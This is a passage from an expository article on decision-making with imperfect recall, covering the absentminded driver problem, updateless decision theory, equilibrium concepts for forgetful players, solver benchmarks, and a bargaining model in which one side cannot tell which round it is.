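The middle row shows Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency. Under the frequency belief, only p = 4/9 passes. Under Z-consistent beliefs, α = 1 − p/2. Substituting this into their formula for the best new rule, (7α − 3)/(6α), and setting the result equal to p gives 3p² − 9.5p + 4 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 1/2.

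In the bottom row, he reasons evidentially, so considering a new rule also changes his view of where he is. With frequency beliefs, he gets about 0.53, using a formula that Schwarz traces to the appendix of Rabinowicz's 2003 paper. This combination counts the second intersection twice, like the evidential thirder in the betting example. With Z-consistent beliefs, the routes have the same probabilities as they did in the bar, so he maximises 4p − 3p² and gets 2/3.

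That last result requires him to take the probabilities of whole routes from the Z-consistent belief. If he takes only the probability of his location from it and otherwise uses the coin's known chances, his expected payoff is 6p − 6.5p² + 1.5p³, which is highest at p of about 0.58. A halfer who wants to reach the best plan must therefore either accept Schwarz's odd expectation about the coin or calculate with whole routes and leave his location out of the calculation.

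The figure of 0.74 also depends on the assumption that a coin toss is worth the average of its two possible results. In Schwarz's draft, that assumption fails because the driver's choice of coin affects what he believes about how it will land. If he expects to continue with probability 0.74 at the other intersection, then exiting for certain and continuing for certain are each worth about 1.49 to him, but tossing a coin with that bias is worth only 1.32. He then has no stable rule. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes a reading of the problem on which the choice remains unstable even when the driver may randomise.

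In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) combines halfing and thirding with causal and evidential decision theory and finds that the four combinations lead to different solutions. In the calculations here, causal thirders and evidential halfers choose the same coin, but once the driver is on the road, thirders value the trip at 8/5 and halfers at 4/3.

### Why two combinations recover the best plan

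The agreement on 2/3 reflects a general result. In any one-player problem, the best advance plan passes the evidential test with Z-consistent beliefs, and any rule that passes that test also passes the causal test with frequency beliefs. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), whose work followed Briggs's (2010) analysis of how each belief about Sleeping Beauty fits with a decision theory.

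The evidential test can be stricter than the causal test. In the earlier example, the driver gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for passing both. Always exiting passes the causal test, but an evidential driver with Z-consistent beliefs compares exiting at both intersections with continuing at both, so he accepts only the best plan, which is always to continue.

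If the player has only one information set and is certain to reach it, this evidential calculation is identical to the one in the bar, so it gives the same answer. When there are several information sets, it can fail to rule out an inferior plan. The person who always uses the worse of two passwords passes both tests, because he chooses the password in one information set and repeats it in another.

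The causal test is weaker because it checks only the slope of the planning payoff. It therefore misses improvements that require a large change or a change in two places at once.

This weakness has a practical advantage. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, but Tewolde and colleagues show that action-optimal rules are the points where standard hill-climbing methods stop. A computer can therefore look for one by repeatedly making small improvements to the payoff. Finding a good one is harder, because deciding whether any action-optimal rule reaches a given payoff is again NP-hard.

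Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal approach to Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box alone or together with $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if he expects her to take it alone. Under causal decision theory she should normally take both, since she cannot change what is in the box. But if the predictor simulates her to make his prediction, she may be the simulation, and then her choice determines what goes into the box. If she gives this a probability of 1/2, the expected value of taking the closed box alone is $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

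Like the driver, the agent whose choice is predicted makes the same choice in two places without knowing which one she is in. Cooper and colleagues prove that causal reasoning can support the best advance policy in many such problems if the prediction varies smoothly with her policy. If the prediction changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable belief about her location will always lead causal reasoning to support the best policy.

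### Following the best plan without updating

Since 2009, contributors to the online forum LessWrong have argued for a simpler approach, which they call updateless decision theory. At each intersection, the driver should ask which rule would have been best to adopt before the trip, and follow it. He maximises 4p − 3p² wherever he is and continues with probability 2/3. He can still respond to what he sees, because a rule may prescribe different actions for different information sets, but he doesn't revise his probabilities and then choose again using the new ones.

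One argument for this approach is that the driver can't use the probability of being at the first intersection to choose a rule, because he can't calculate that probability until he has settled on how often to continue. The approach also gives an answer when action-optimality gives none or several. A driver who can't randomize should always continue, although no fixed rule is action-optimal for him. When several rules are action-optimal, he follows the one that is best when judged in advance.

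Even people who accept this recommendation have found it unsatisfying, because it makes no use of what the driver believes about his location. They wanted a method that leads to good decisions and also makes sense of his beliefs. People may also find it unnatural to disregard such a belief when they act. In Piccione and Rubinstein's terms, someone who accepts the updateless view keeps the principle that one should stick to the best plan and gives up the principle that one should always maximise expected payoff given one's current beliefs. The driver can use this view to decide what to do, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the reasoning that tempts him.

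An updateless driver doesn't need a probability for his location, even when he bets. If someone offers him the $30 ticket at every intersection, he compares the policies of always buying and never buying. Always buying gains $5 a trip, so he buys, just as a causal decision maker with frequency beliefs would. We therefore can't tell from his bets what he believes about where he is, or whether he believes anything about it.

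### Whether a location can have a probability

Some forum participants conclude that the driver should have no belief about where he is. On a trip that passes both intersections, "he is at the first intersection" is true at one time and false at another, so it isn't an event that either happens or doesn't on a given trip. dadadarren likewise argues that probabilities about one's own location are invalid, and that any payoff calculated from them is meaningless.

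In *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, Spohn (2025) also locates the puzzle in beliefs of this kind, but he doesn't reject them. He calls them indexical, meaning that their truth depends on who holds them, where and when. He argues that existing solutions share an assumption about how such beliefs relate to ordinary beliefs about the world. He states this assumption as a general principle of symmetry, which entails the favoured solution.

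In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2023) examine two kinds of model. In one, the driver reasons before the trip about how absentminded he will be. The possibilities he considers are mutually exclusive and don't depend on what he does, as Savage's theory requires. In the other, the possibilities include his own position on the road.

In the comments on dadadarren's post, a participant called Measure reports running the trip many times with p = 4/9. The driver made 9/13 of his decisions at the first intersection, as the frequency belief predicts. The average payoff was about 1.19 for decisions at the first intersection and about 2.67 for decisions at the second. Weighting these by how often each decision occurred gives 1.64, although the average payoff per trip was only 1.19. The higher figure can therefore be measured, but it is an average over decisions rather than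 trips.

Another participant, JBlack, defends probabilities about location with an example in which the higher kind of average is the right one to maximise. A road has 1,000 intersections. Exiting at the first pays $100, exiting at the second pays nothing, exiting at any later one pays $101, and staying on to the end pays nothing. A single absentminded driver gets $100 if he always exits and averages about $99 a trip if he has a 2% chance of exiting at each intersection, so he should always exit.

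JBlack then supposes that a different driver, chosen by lottery, makes the decision at each intersection the car reaches, and that each of them receives the full payoff for the place where the car leaves the road. If they all exit 2% of the time, a driver who has to decide is probably already past the second intersection, and he expects about $100.92, compared with $100 if they always exit. Exiting 2% of the time is better because everyone who makes a decision on a long trip now receives its full payoff.

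## Why does backward induction need perfect recall?

Backward induction turns one long problem into several short ones. A driver who recognises the intersections can use it to get home, and two bargainers who both know the deadline can use it to work back from the last round to the current offer. Hillas and Kvasov point out in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* that the theorists who refined this reasoning for games with several players explicitly limited it to players with perfect recall.

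### What the method relies on

To work backwards, a player must be able to solve the last decision without knowing what he chose earlier. Otherwise he would need to know the beginning of his plan before he could work out the end. He must also be able to replace the last stage with a single number, its value to him, before he moves to the previous stage.

These conditions hold if the player always knows where he is. If he doesn't, his best last action depends on his beliefs, which might depend on how he has played so far. Perfect recall rules this out. The probability of reaching a decision point is the probability of the events outside the player's control that lead there, multiplied by the probability of his own actions along the way. With perfect recall, he takes the same actions to reach every point in an information set, so their probability cancels when he compares the points. Suppose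 a fair coin lands out of his sight and he decides with probability g to guess the result. He reaches the heads and tails decision points with probability g/2 each, so he gives heads a probability of 1/2 whatever g is.

A player with perfect recall can check a plan one information set at a time. The plan is optimal if, at every information set he might reach, he could not do better by changing only his action there. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. Solving the problem piece by piece therefore gives the same result as solving it all at once.

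The absentminded driver meets none of the conditions. He cannot choose what to do at the second intersection separately, because the same instruction applies at the first. The probabilities of his own actions do not cancel from his beliefs, because he must have continued once to be at the second intersection but not to be at the first. He therefore assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first, where p is his probability of continuing. The value of reaching the second intersection also depends on p. It is 4 − 3p, which equals 4 if he always exits, 2 under the best plan and 1 if he always continues. If he used 4 regardless of his rule, he would conclude that he should continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, which no single rule allows.

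### Searching for a rule that supports itself

The driver can avoid working backwards by guessing what rule he follows, finding the best action given that guess, and checking whether the action agrees with the rule. Aumann, Hart and Perry use this test for action-optimality. A rule that passes it is called a fixed point.

Backward induction ends after a known number of steps, but this search may not. If the driver first guesses that he always continues, repeating the calculation makes him alternate between always exiting and always continuing, without reaching 2/3.

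### Forgetting a chance event

The same circularity can arise for a player who is not absentminded. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, which Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and can stop, for a payoff of 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets the result and must name a side of the coin. After heads, he gets 3 for naming heads and −6 for naming tails. After tails, he gets 4 for naming tails and −2 for naming heads. Battigalli's woman with a prize of 2 faces the same problem with different payoffs.

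| After heads | After tails | Side he names if he goes on | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Either | 2 |
| Stop | Go on | Tails | 3 |
| Go on | Stop | Heads | 2.5 |
| Go on | Go on | Heads | 0.5 |
| Go on | Go on | Tails | −1 |

The player's best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on after tails and name tails. This plan has an average payoff of 3. If he could remember the toss, he would always go on and name the correct side, for an average of 3.5.

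Naming a side is a separate decision here, with its own information set that no path crosses twice, but the best choice still depends on what he did before. Suppose he goes on with probability a after heads and b after tails. When he has to name a side, he gives heads a probability of a/(a + b), and naming heads is better if this is above 2/5, or equivalently if a is more than two-thirds of b. But whether he should go on after heads or tails depends on which side he will name, so he can't settle either decision first.

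The best plan is also time-inconsistent. Once he has seen heads, he would rather go on and name heads, for 3 instead of 2. If he had chosen the plan worth 2.5, he would want to change it after seeing tails, and go on and name tails for 4 instead of 2. Halpern and Pass point out that no plan looks best to him both after heads and after tails. He can't make both changes, because he would have to name different sides in two situations that he can't tell apart.

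He also has to remember his plan. A player with perfect recall could forget it and work it out again at each step, even if several plans tied for best. But suppose the two sides of the coin are symmetrical, so that after tails, naming heads pays −6 and naming tails pays 3. Two plans then tie for best at 2.5: go on only after heads and name heads, or go on only after tails and name tails. A player who has forgotten which one he chose doesn't know what to name. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop after either result, which is worth only 2.

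### A bad plan that no single change improves

In Example 3, the password problem, the player forgets his own action instead of a chance event. If he checks one information set at a time, he finds no reason to abandon the worse password.

Hillas and Kvasov build a two-player game around this weakness. Player 1 can take an outside option that gives 2 to her and 6 to player 2. If she declines it, player 2 makes two choices and forgets the first before he makes the second. Each choice is like picking the good or the bad password. Both players get 4 if he picks the good one twice, 1 if he picks the bad one twice, and 0 if his choices don't match.

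If player 2 plans to use the bad password, player 1 takes the outside option and player 2 gets 6. This threat is not credible, because if she declined the outside option, he would do better to use the good password. Backward induction is supposed to eliminate such threats. The correct answer is that player 1 declines the outside option and both get 4, but the threat also passes a test that considers only one change at a time.

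### When optimal and time-consistent plans coincide

The worse password fails Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, because the player can decide at the first choice to use the better one both times. Their Proposition 2 shows that, under two conditions, a plan passes the test exactly when it is optimal. The player must not be absentminded, and if a chance move separated two paths to the same information set, he must have passed through the same information sets on both.

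The password problem meets these conditions, since it contains no chance moves. The coin problem does not, because one path to the naming decision passes through "he has seen heads" and the other through "he has seen tails". Perfect recall is therefore sufficient but not necessary for time consistency, since the best plan can remain time-consistent even when a player forgets his own actions.

Suppose that at some information set the player finds a better way to go on than his original plan. He could not have included this improvement in the plan if it required one action at a later information set when he arrives from the first set and another when he arrives from elsewhere. A player who is not absentminded never needs to randomise, so he can use a fixed plan, which selects a single action at each of his decisions. Two paths that are both possible under such a plan can separate only at a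 chance move. By the condition on chance moves, he then passes through the same information sets on both paths, so either both go through the first set or neither does. He could therefore have included the improvement in his original plan, which means that plan was not optimal.

Perfect recall requires slightly more than remembering what one knew about chance events, as Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6 shows. A traveller will pass a church and a bridge, in an order decided by a fair coin toss he never sees. He recognises each landmark but can't remember whether he has already passed the other. His payoff is 3 if he stops at the first landmark he reaches, 0 if he stops at the second, and 2 if he passes both.

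If he plans never to stop, then at the church he thinks he is equally likely to be at his first landmark or his second. Stopping would be worth 1.5 on average, less than the 2 he gets by going on. Changing what he does at the bridge as well would not help. The same is true at the bridge, so the plan is time-consistent. But if he planned to stop at both landmarks, he would always stop at the first one and get 3.

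### Equilibria that disappear

Every finite game with several players has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies if the players have perfect recall. Isbell and Kuhn showed that such an equilibrium may not exist if a player forgets.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. One of them wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten it. If his two choices disagree, he loses.

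Whatever Alice does, one side of the coin would beat her at least half the time, and Bob could choose that side on both occasions. But if he is predictable, she can beat him every time, so he has to randomise. When he tosses a coin separately on each occasion, his choices sometimes disagree, and he wins less often than he would by sticking to the better side. At least one player therefore has a reason to change under every pair of behavioural strategies. Hillas and Kvasov's general explanation fits this case: the usual definition of equilibrium lets a player coordinate his choices when he deviates but not when he follows his equilibrium strategy. A mixed strategy lets Bob coordinate his two choices, which restores the equilibrium.

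Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, show the same failure with absentmindedness. Their driver is fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or further along the highway. A camera at the second exit always catches her. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 otherwise. If she continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, her chance of escape is

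p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any q above 0, this is a U-shaped curve in p, so one of the two fixed rules, always continuing or always exiting, is always better for her than tossing a coin at each intersection. But if she follows a fixed rule, the policeman knows where to wait. Tossing a fair coin once before the trip to choose between the two rules would let her escape half the time in equilibrium. In some games even this kind of randomisation is not enough. Halpern and Pass cite an example of Isbell's in which a player has to toss a coin at the start to choose among behavioural strategies that involve further tosses.

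Sequential equilibrium, the standard extension of backward induction to games with hidden information, also loses some of its usual properties when players forget. It requires each player's strategy to be optimal from every information set onward, given beliefs that fit the strategies. With perfect recall, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues credit Jeffrey Kline with showing in 2005 that this can fail without perfect recall.

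The traveller's plan never to stop is an example. It is the best way to go on from either landmark, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. With one player, a Nash equilibrium is a best plan, and this plan is worth 2 when another is worth 3. The absentminded driver's 4/9 rule also meets the requirement of being the best way to go on, but his best plan does not. Halpern and Pass conclude that his problem has no sequential equilibrium, but their calculation starts from the best plan, so it rules out only that plan.

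### Three repaired definitions

Theorists have responded by redefining equilibrium for forgetful players. They disagree mainly about which changes a player should consider when she tests her strategy.

| Definition | What a player may change | When she may randomise | Is the worse password excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | One action, on one occasion | At each information set | No |
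| Halpern and Pass | Actions at a group of information sets and at any set that always comes after the group | At the start and at each information set | Yes |
| Hillas and Kvasov | Actions at any group of information sets | At the start and at each information set | Yes |

Lambert and colleagues use the modified multiself approach to define four kinds of equilibrium, from weak to strict, which reduce to the standard concepts under perfect recall. They prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind. Their proof uses frequency beliefs, and they leave open whether the result holds under other beliefs.

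In the game with the policeman, the driver continues with probability 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. At an intersection, she finds exiting and continuing equally good. Judged before she sets off, however, this is the worst rule she could follow against that policeman, because it lies at the bottom of the U-shaped curve. She escapes 38% of the time, but would escape 55% of the time if she always took the first exit. An equilibrium of this kind always exists, but it may be a poor guide for a player who can plan ahead. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that such players may need a different concept, and regard theirs as particularly relevant to organisations whose agents cannot coordinate.

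Letting a player change several actions at once eliminates the worse password but can go too far. Hillas and Kvasov illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses between two routes, T and B. After B, player 2 can end the game, with a payoff of 1 for each player, or continue. He later chooses U or D without knowing whether player 1 chose T or he himself continued after B. After T, they each get 2 from U and nothing from D. After B, they each get nothing from U and 3 from D.

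In one equilibrium, player 1 takes T and player 2 chooses U, though player 2 would have ended the game after B. Hillas and Kvasov consider this equilibrium reasonable. But if player 2 were at B and could change both his actions, he would continue and choose D, for a payoff of 3. That would upset the equilibrium, even though choosing D would lower his payoff by 2 whenever player 1 took T.

One solution lets a player change his actions at any group of information sets, but he must judge the change knowing only that play has reached at least one of them. Player 2 reaches his choice between U and D when player 1 takes T, so he still expects T and has no reason to switch to D. In the password game, he makes both choices only after player 1 has declined the outside option, so he compares payoffs of 1 and 4 and gives up the bad password.

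Halpern and Pass let a player who tests a change at one information set also change actions at later sets, but only at those that can't be reached any other way. In the coin problem, the player who sees heads may not change which side he names, because he also faces that decision after tails. This rule keeps the plan worth 3 as an equilibrium, but it also keeps the plan worth 2.5. Halpern and Pass therefore also test changes at groups of information sets. If the player considers heads and tails together, he can change everything that follows, and only the plan worth 3 remains an equilibrium. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and that every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

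This definition is equivalent to Hillas and Kvasov's unless someone is absentminded. Suppose a player comes to a sign where left pays 2 and right leads to a second stop. At the second stop, she can leave and get 1, or go on to a third stop with an identical sign, where left pays 0 and right pays 1.5. She plans to go left at the sign, so she should never reach the second stop. If she does, Halpern and Pass treat her arrival as a slip and assume she will go left at the next sign, so she should leave. As Halpern and Pass read them, Hillas and Kvasov infer that she goes right at these signs, so she should go on.

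Halpern and Pass model second thoughts with a separate game. At each decision point, the player has a small probability of being able to switch to a new strategy and remember it, which can happen only once. As this probability approaches zero, the driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 ordinarily and with probability 1/3 if he gets the opportunity to switch. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver was tempted to make the same switch, but here the driver plans it from the start, so he is not being inconsistent. Halpern and Pass conclude that the right definition depends partly on why the player forgets.

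### The best plan as the peak of a polynomial

A single player who cannot use backward induction can still compare whole plans. The probability of each ending is a product of chance probabilities and the probabilities of his own actions. Multiplying by the payoffs and adding up gives a polynomial, and the best plan is where it is highest. The absentminded driver's polynomial is 4p − 3p². For the coin problem, if c is the probability of naming heads, it is

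2 − 4a + b + (4.5a − 3b)c.

The best value of c depends on whether 4.5a − 3b is positive, and therefore on a and b. If the player remembered the toss, he could choose one probability of naming heads after heads, c₁, and another after tails, c₂. His expected payoff would be

2 − 4a + b + 4.5ac₁ − 3bc₂.

Since a and b cannot be negative, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 are best for any values of a and b. The player can therefore use backward induction, settling the last decisions first.

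Conversely, any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1 corresponds to some decision problem with imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with 2x²y − 3xyz. Each variable becomes an information set, and chance picks one of two paths, one for each term, with equal probability. If the player continues every time, the path through x twice and y once pays 4, and the path through x, y and z pays −6. All other endings pay 0. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising such polynomials in general, which is NP-hard. It is still NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a given payoff or every plan falls short of it by a fixed margin.

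Economists now use these concepts to study delegation to AI systems. Until recently, researchers had mostly solved small examples by hand. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde and colleagues provide the first set of benchmarks, with 61 problems whose trees have up to 23 million points. Some involve an agent that cannot tell a test from the real situation, others resemble the game Battleship except that the player forgets his misses, and the rest are random.

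Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. The other methods look for action-optimal rules. Gradient descent, a standard hill-climbing method, found one on 72% of the problems. A version of regret matching found one on 90%. This method keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, then favours the actions with the highest positive totals. Tewolde and colleagues brought it to this kind of problem from work on poker and other two-player games.

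Regret matching was also often much faster. On a random problem with 13 million points, it finished in under 18 minutes, while gradient descent did not finish within the experiment's limits. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, found an action-optimal rule on 98% of the problems, but only after trying 27 settings for each, whereas regret matching needs no tuning. The regret-matching methods also matched the highest payoff found by any method on 70% to 74% of the problems, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent.

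In the results that Tewolde and colleagues highlight, the faster methods found the best plan whenever Gurobi had established what it was. The faster methods are not guaranteed to do so elsewhere, and Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on an action-optimal rule whose payoff is arbitrarily far below the best.

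## What happens when one bargainer cannot tell which round it is?

Many legal disputes go on for months and then settle just before trial, which lawyers call settling "on the courthouse steps". Classic models of bargaining with a deadline predict immediate agreement instead, because both sides can work out how the last round would end and have no reason to wait for it. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025, since revised) shows that this reasoning can break down when one bargainer, like the absentminded driver, cannot tell which round it is.

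The easiest example of such a bargainer to picture is an organisation. A prosecutor's office may send a different attorney to each stage of a plea negotiation, and a company may replace its legal team halfway through a merger. Each newcomer sees the current offer but may not know which offers colleagues have already rejected. Wittbrodt's literary example is *Jarndyce and Jarndyce*, the lawsuit in Dickens's *Bleak House* that goes on until legal fees have used up the whole inheritance. He also cites a study of more than 300 mergers and acquisitions between 2010 and 2022, over 40% of which took longer than expected, though this figure does not show that forgetting caused the delays.

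### The game

Two parties have up to T rounds to divide a pie worth 1. In each round, the proposer makes one of two offers. A greedy offer gives her 3/4 and the responder 1/4, and a fair offer gives each 1/2. If the responder accepts, the game ends. If he rejects all T offers, both get nothing. Wittbrodt suggests that the parties may have only two options because they cannot split the assets that make up the pie or pay each other to make up the difference.

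The players may also care about time. A deal reached one round later is worth δ times as much to them, where the discount factor δ is at most 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1, and if δ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the deal's value.

The proposer remembers everything and always knows the round. The responder sees the current offer but doesn't know the round or remember earlier offers. He therefore has two information sets, one for greedy offers and one for fair offers. He never gets a better offer than the fair one, so he always accepts it. His strategy then depends only on r, the probability that he accepts a greedy offer.

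### Why talks end at once when both sides know the round

Suppose first that the responder also knows which round it is. In the last round, he gets nothing if he refuses, so he accepts any offer. The proposer knows this and makes a greedy one. In the round before, the responder knows that refusing would only get him the same 1/4 a round later, so he accepts a greedy offer then too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so the proposer makes a greedy offer in round one and the responder accepts it, even if the deadline is a hundred rounds away.

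Bargainers can agree immediately even when both sides make offers. *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (Battigalli, 2023) analyzes a two-round game in which Ann makes the first offer and Bob the second. If they still disagree, they receive a default split one round later. Suppose the default is half each and the discount factor δ is 0.9. In round two, Ann would accept 0.45, so Bob could keep 0.55. Waiting for that is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 to Bob in round one, so Ann offers him 0.495 and he accepts. Battigalli attributes the immediate deal to impatience and to Ann's knowledge of the lowest offer Bob would accept.

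When waiting costs nothing, the responder in Wittbrodt's game is indifferent between accepting a greedy offer now and accepting the same offer later. Battigalli points out that such ties allow delay under a weaker standard of rationality, which does not require an indifferent responder to accept. But waiting would not get the responder better terms. He ends up with 1/4 as long as he knows when the last round has come.

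### The step that fails

Backward induction starts from the claim that the responder accepts any offer in the last round, and he would if he knew it was the last round. But he sees the same greedy offer in every round and has to respond to it by the same rule, so he cannot decide to reject it early and accept it at the end. If his rule is to reject a greedy offer half the time, he also rejects it half the time in the last round, and gets nothing when he does.

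If the proposer thinks the responder is likely to reject a greedy offer in the last round, she may do better to make a fair one. The chance of a fair offer at the end then gives the responder a reason to reject greedy offers earlier. His best rule therefore depends on what she offers in the last round, which depends on his rule. As with the driver, no last decision can be settled first, so solving the game means finding strategies that are each a best response to the other.

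### Multiselves bargaining equilibrium

Wittbrodt calls his solution a multiselves bargaining equilibrium. The 2025 version of the paper calls it an Aumann-Hart-Perry equilibrium, because the responder reasons as Aumann, Hart and Perry say the driver should.

In equilibrium, the proposer must make her best offer in every round, given r and her later offers. When the responder receives a greedy offer, his belief about the round must be the frequency belief, which weights each round by how often greedy offers reach him there over many negotiations. His r must also be action-optimal, meaning that it is the best probability of accepting the offer in front of him, given that he follows r in every other round. These requirements make the solution a special case of the equilibrium that Lambert and colleagues defined for forgetful players.

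The revised paper has another condition, which matters only when delay does not reduce payoffs (δ = 1). If the proposer makes a greedy offer in round one, the responder must accept it with some probability above zero. Without this condition, she could open with a greedy offer that she knows he will reject and then make a fair one at no loss, so the model would allow pointless delay.

### Three outcomes for patient players

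With two rounds and δ above 1/2, one can find every equilibrium by comparing r with 2/3. In the last round, a fair offer gives the proposer 1/2 for certain, and a greedy offer gives her 3r/4 on average. The two payoffs are equal when r = 2/3.

If r is above 2/3, the proposer makes a greedy offer in both round one and the last round. The responder then has nothing better to wait for, so he should accept every time. This gives the greedy outcome, in which r = 1 and the parties agree at once, as they do under perfect recall.

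If r is below 2/3, any last-round offer is fair. A greedy offer can then come only in round one, where rejecting it is worth δ/2 to the responder, which is more than 1/4, so he would reject any greedy offer the proposer made. Knowing this, she would rather make a fair offer immediately than wait a round. This gives the fair outcome, in which the parties split the pie equally in round one.

If r is exactly 2/3, the proposer is willing to make either offer in the last round. She starts with a greedy offer, the responder sometimes rejects it, and the talks may run to the deadline or fail.

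Wittbrodt proves that the same three outcomes are the only ones for any number of rounds, provided the players are patient enough. The required δ rises with the number of rounds, because a responder who holds out for a fair offer at the end must wait longer.

### The offer that nobody makes

In the fair outcome, the responder gets 1/2 because he would reject a greedy offer, but he never receives one. The outcome therefore depends on what he would believe if he did. If he thought it was the last round, he would accept, and the proposer would go back to greedy offers.

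Wittbrodt assumes that the forgetful bargainer would think it was round one. He would then expect a fair offer in the next round, worth δ/2, and reject the 1/4. In an example from Battigalli, an ordinary bargainer, Bob, faces the same choice. He can take a quarter of the pie now or refuse and receive half of it one round later. He refuses if δ is above 1/2, even though he knows which round it is.

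One can test such a belief by supposing that the proposer makes greedy offers by mistake with some small probability, working out the frequency belief, and letting the probability shrink to zero. When Wittbrodt does this with mistakes that become rarer in later rounds, the responder becomes certain that he is in round one.

The result does not depend on that pattern. The responder always accepts a fair offer, so the talks reach round two only if the proposer made a greedy offer in round one. That offer was a mistake, and a greedy offer in round two would be her second. If she makes a mistake in one round out of a hundred, a greedy offer is at least a hundred times as likely to come in round one as in round two.

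The belief is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, but it still requires the responder to treat a greedy offer as a slip. If he took the offer as a sign that the proposer is greedy in every round, he would expect nothing better and accept. A real proposer who wanted to avoid the fair outcome might try to persuade him of that.

The proposer must also have no reason to test him. With δ below 1, she will put up with a small chance that he accepts. In round one, a greedy offer brings her 3r/4 + δ(1 − r)/2, which is no more than 1/2 if

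r ≤ (1 − δ)/(3/2 − δ).

When δ = 0.9, the limit is 1/6. When waiting costs nothing, it is 0, so the responder must reject greedy offers without exception.

### The mixed outcome in two rounds

The mixed outcome is the only one with delay. It is simplest to work out with two rounds and δ = 1.

The proposer must be willing to make either offer in round two, so r = 2/3. This number comes entirely from her payoffs. It is what she gets from a fair offer divided by what she gets from a greedy one, or (1/2)/(3/4). In round one, a greedy offer is worth

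(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 2/3

to her, more than the 1/2 she would get from a fair one. She therefore always starts with a greedy offer, since she can still make another if he rejects it.

Let s be the probability that her last offer is greedy. The responder accepts some greedy offers and rejects others, so both actions must be worth the same to him. Accepting brings him 1/4. If he rejects in round one, he next receives either a fair offer, worth 1/2, or a greedy one, which he accepts two times in three and which is therefore worth 1/6. On average, waiting is worth

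(1 − s)(1/2) + s(1/6) = 1/2 − s/3.

If he rejects in round two, he gets nothing.

He doesn't know which of these situations he is in. For every greedy offer he receives in round one, he receives s/3 in round two, because he rejects a third of the first offers and a proportion s of the second offers are greedy. He therefore thinks it is round one with probability 1/(1 + s/3). Rejecting is worth the same as accepting if

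(1/2 − s/3)/(1 + s/3) = 1/4,

which gives s = 3/5.

With this value, he thinks it is round one with probability 5/6. Waiting is worth 3/10 to him in round one and nothing in round two, so its expected value is 5/6 of 3/10, or 1/4. He holds the same belief in round two, which leads him to give up a certain 1/4 one time in three.

| What happens | Probability | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
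| He accepts a greedy offer in round one | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| He rejects it and accepts a fair offer in round two | 2/15 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He rejects it and accepts a greedy offer in round two | 2/15 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| He rejects two greedy offers | 1/15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 4/15 |

Deals come in round one with probability 2/3, in round two with probability 4/15, and never with probability 1/15.

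### Who gains from the forgetting

Wittbrodt describes the responder's "rational confusion" as a source of bargaining power. With perfect recall, the responder would get 1/4 and the proposer 3/4. A forgetful responder gets 1/4, 4/15 or 1/2, depending on the outcome. Forgetting therefore never lowers his equilibrium payoff, whereas it cuts the driver's best payoff by two thirds. The cases differ because the driver has no opponent, while the responder's forgetting changes what the proposer can expect from a greedy offer, and she may adjust her behaviour in his favour.

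In the mixed outcome, however, this power gains the responder an average of only 1/60 of the pie. The proposer loses five times as much, mostly from talks that fail, so most of her loss goes to neither player. Only the fair outcome gives the responder a large advantage, and it involves no delay.

The mixed outcome is also fragile, because a small error in the proposer's expectations would give both players a reason to move towards the greedy or the fair outcome. If she expected the responder to accept slightly more than two greedy offers in three, she would make only greedy offers, and he would do best to accept them all. If she expected him to accept slightly fewer, her last offer would always be fair, and he would do best to reject every greedy one. The model shows that costly delay is possible between rational players, but gives no reason to expect it rather than an immediate deal.

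### More rounds and less patience

The calculation is similar for longer negotiations. When δ = 1, the proposer makes a greedy offer in every round before the last, and in the last round she makes one with probability 3(T − 1)/(4T − 3).

| Number of rounds | Chance that the last offer is greedy | Deal in round one | Deal in the last round | No deal | Responder's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
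| 2 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.086 | 0.025 | 0.253 |
| 4 | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.251 |

The chance of delay stays at 1/3 no matter how distant the deadline is. Wittbrodt stresses this because in many other models delay disappears as the players become patient. But the delay matters less as rounds are added. Talks rarely reach the last round, so they rarely fail, and the responder's extra share almost vanishes. With a very distant deadline, the average deal comes after one and a half rounds.

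With discounting and two rounds, the last offer is greedy with probability

s = (6δ − 3)/(5δ).

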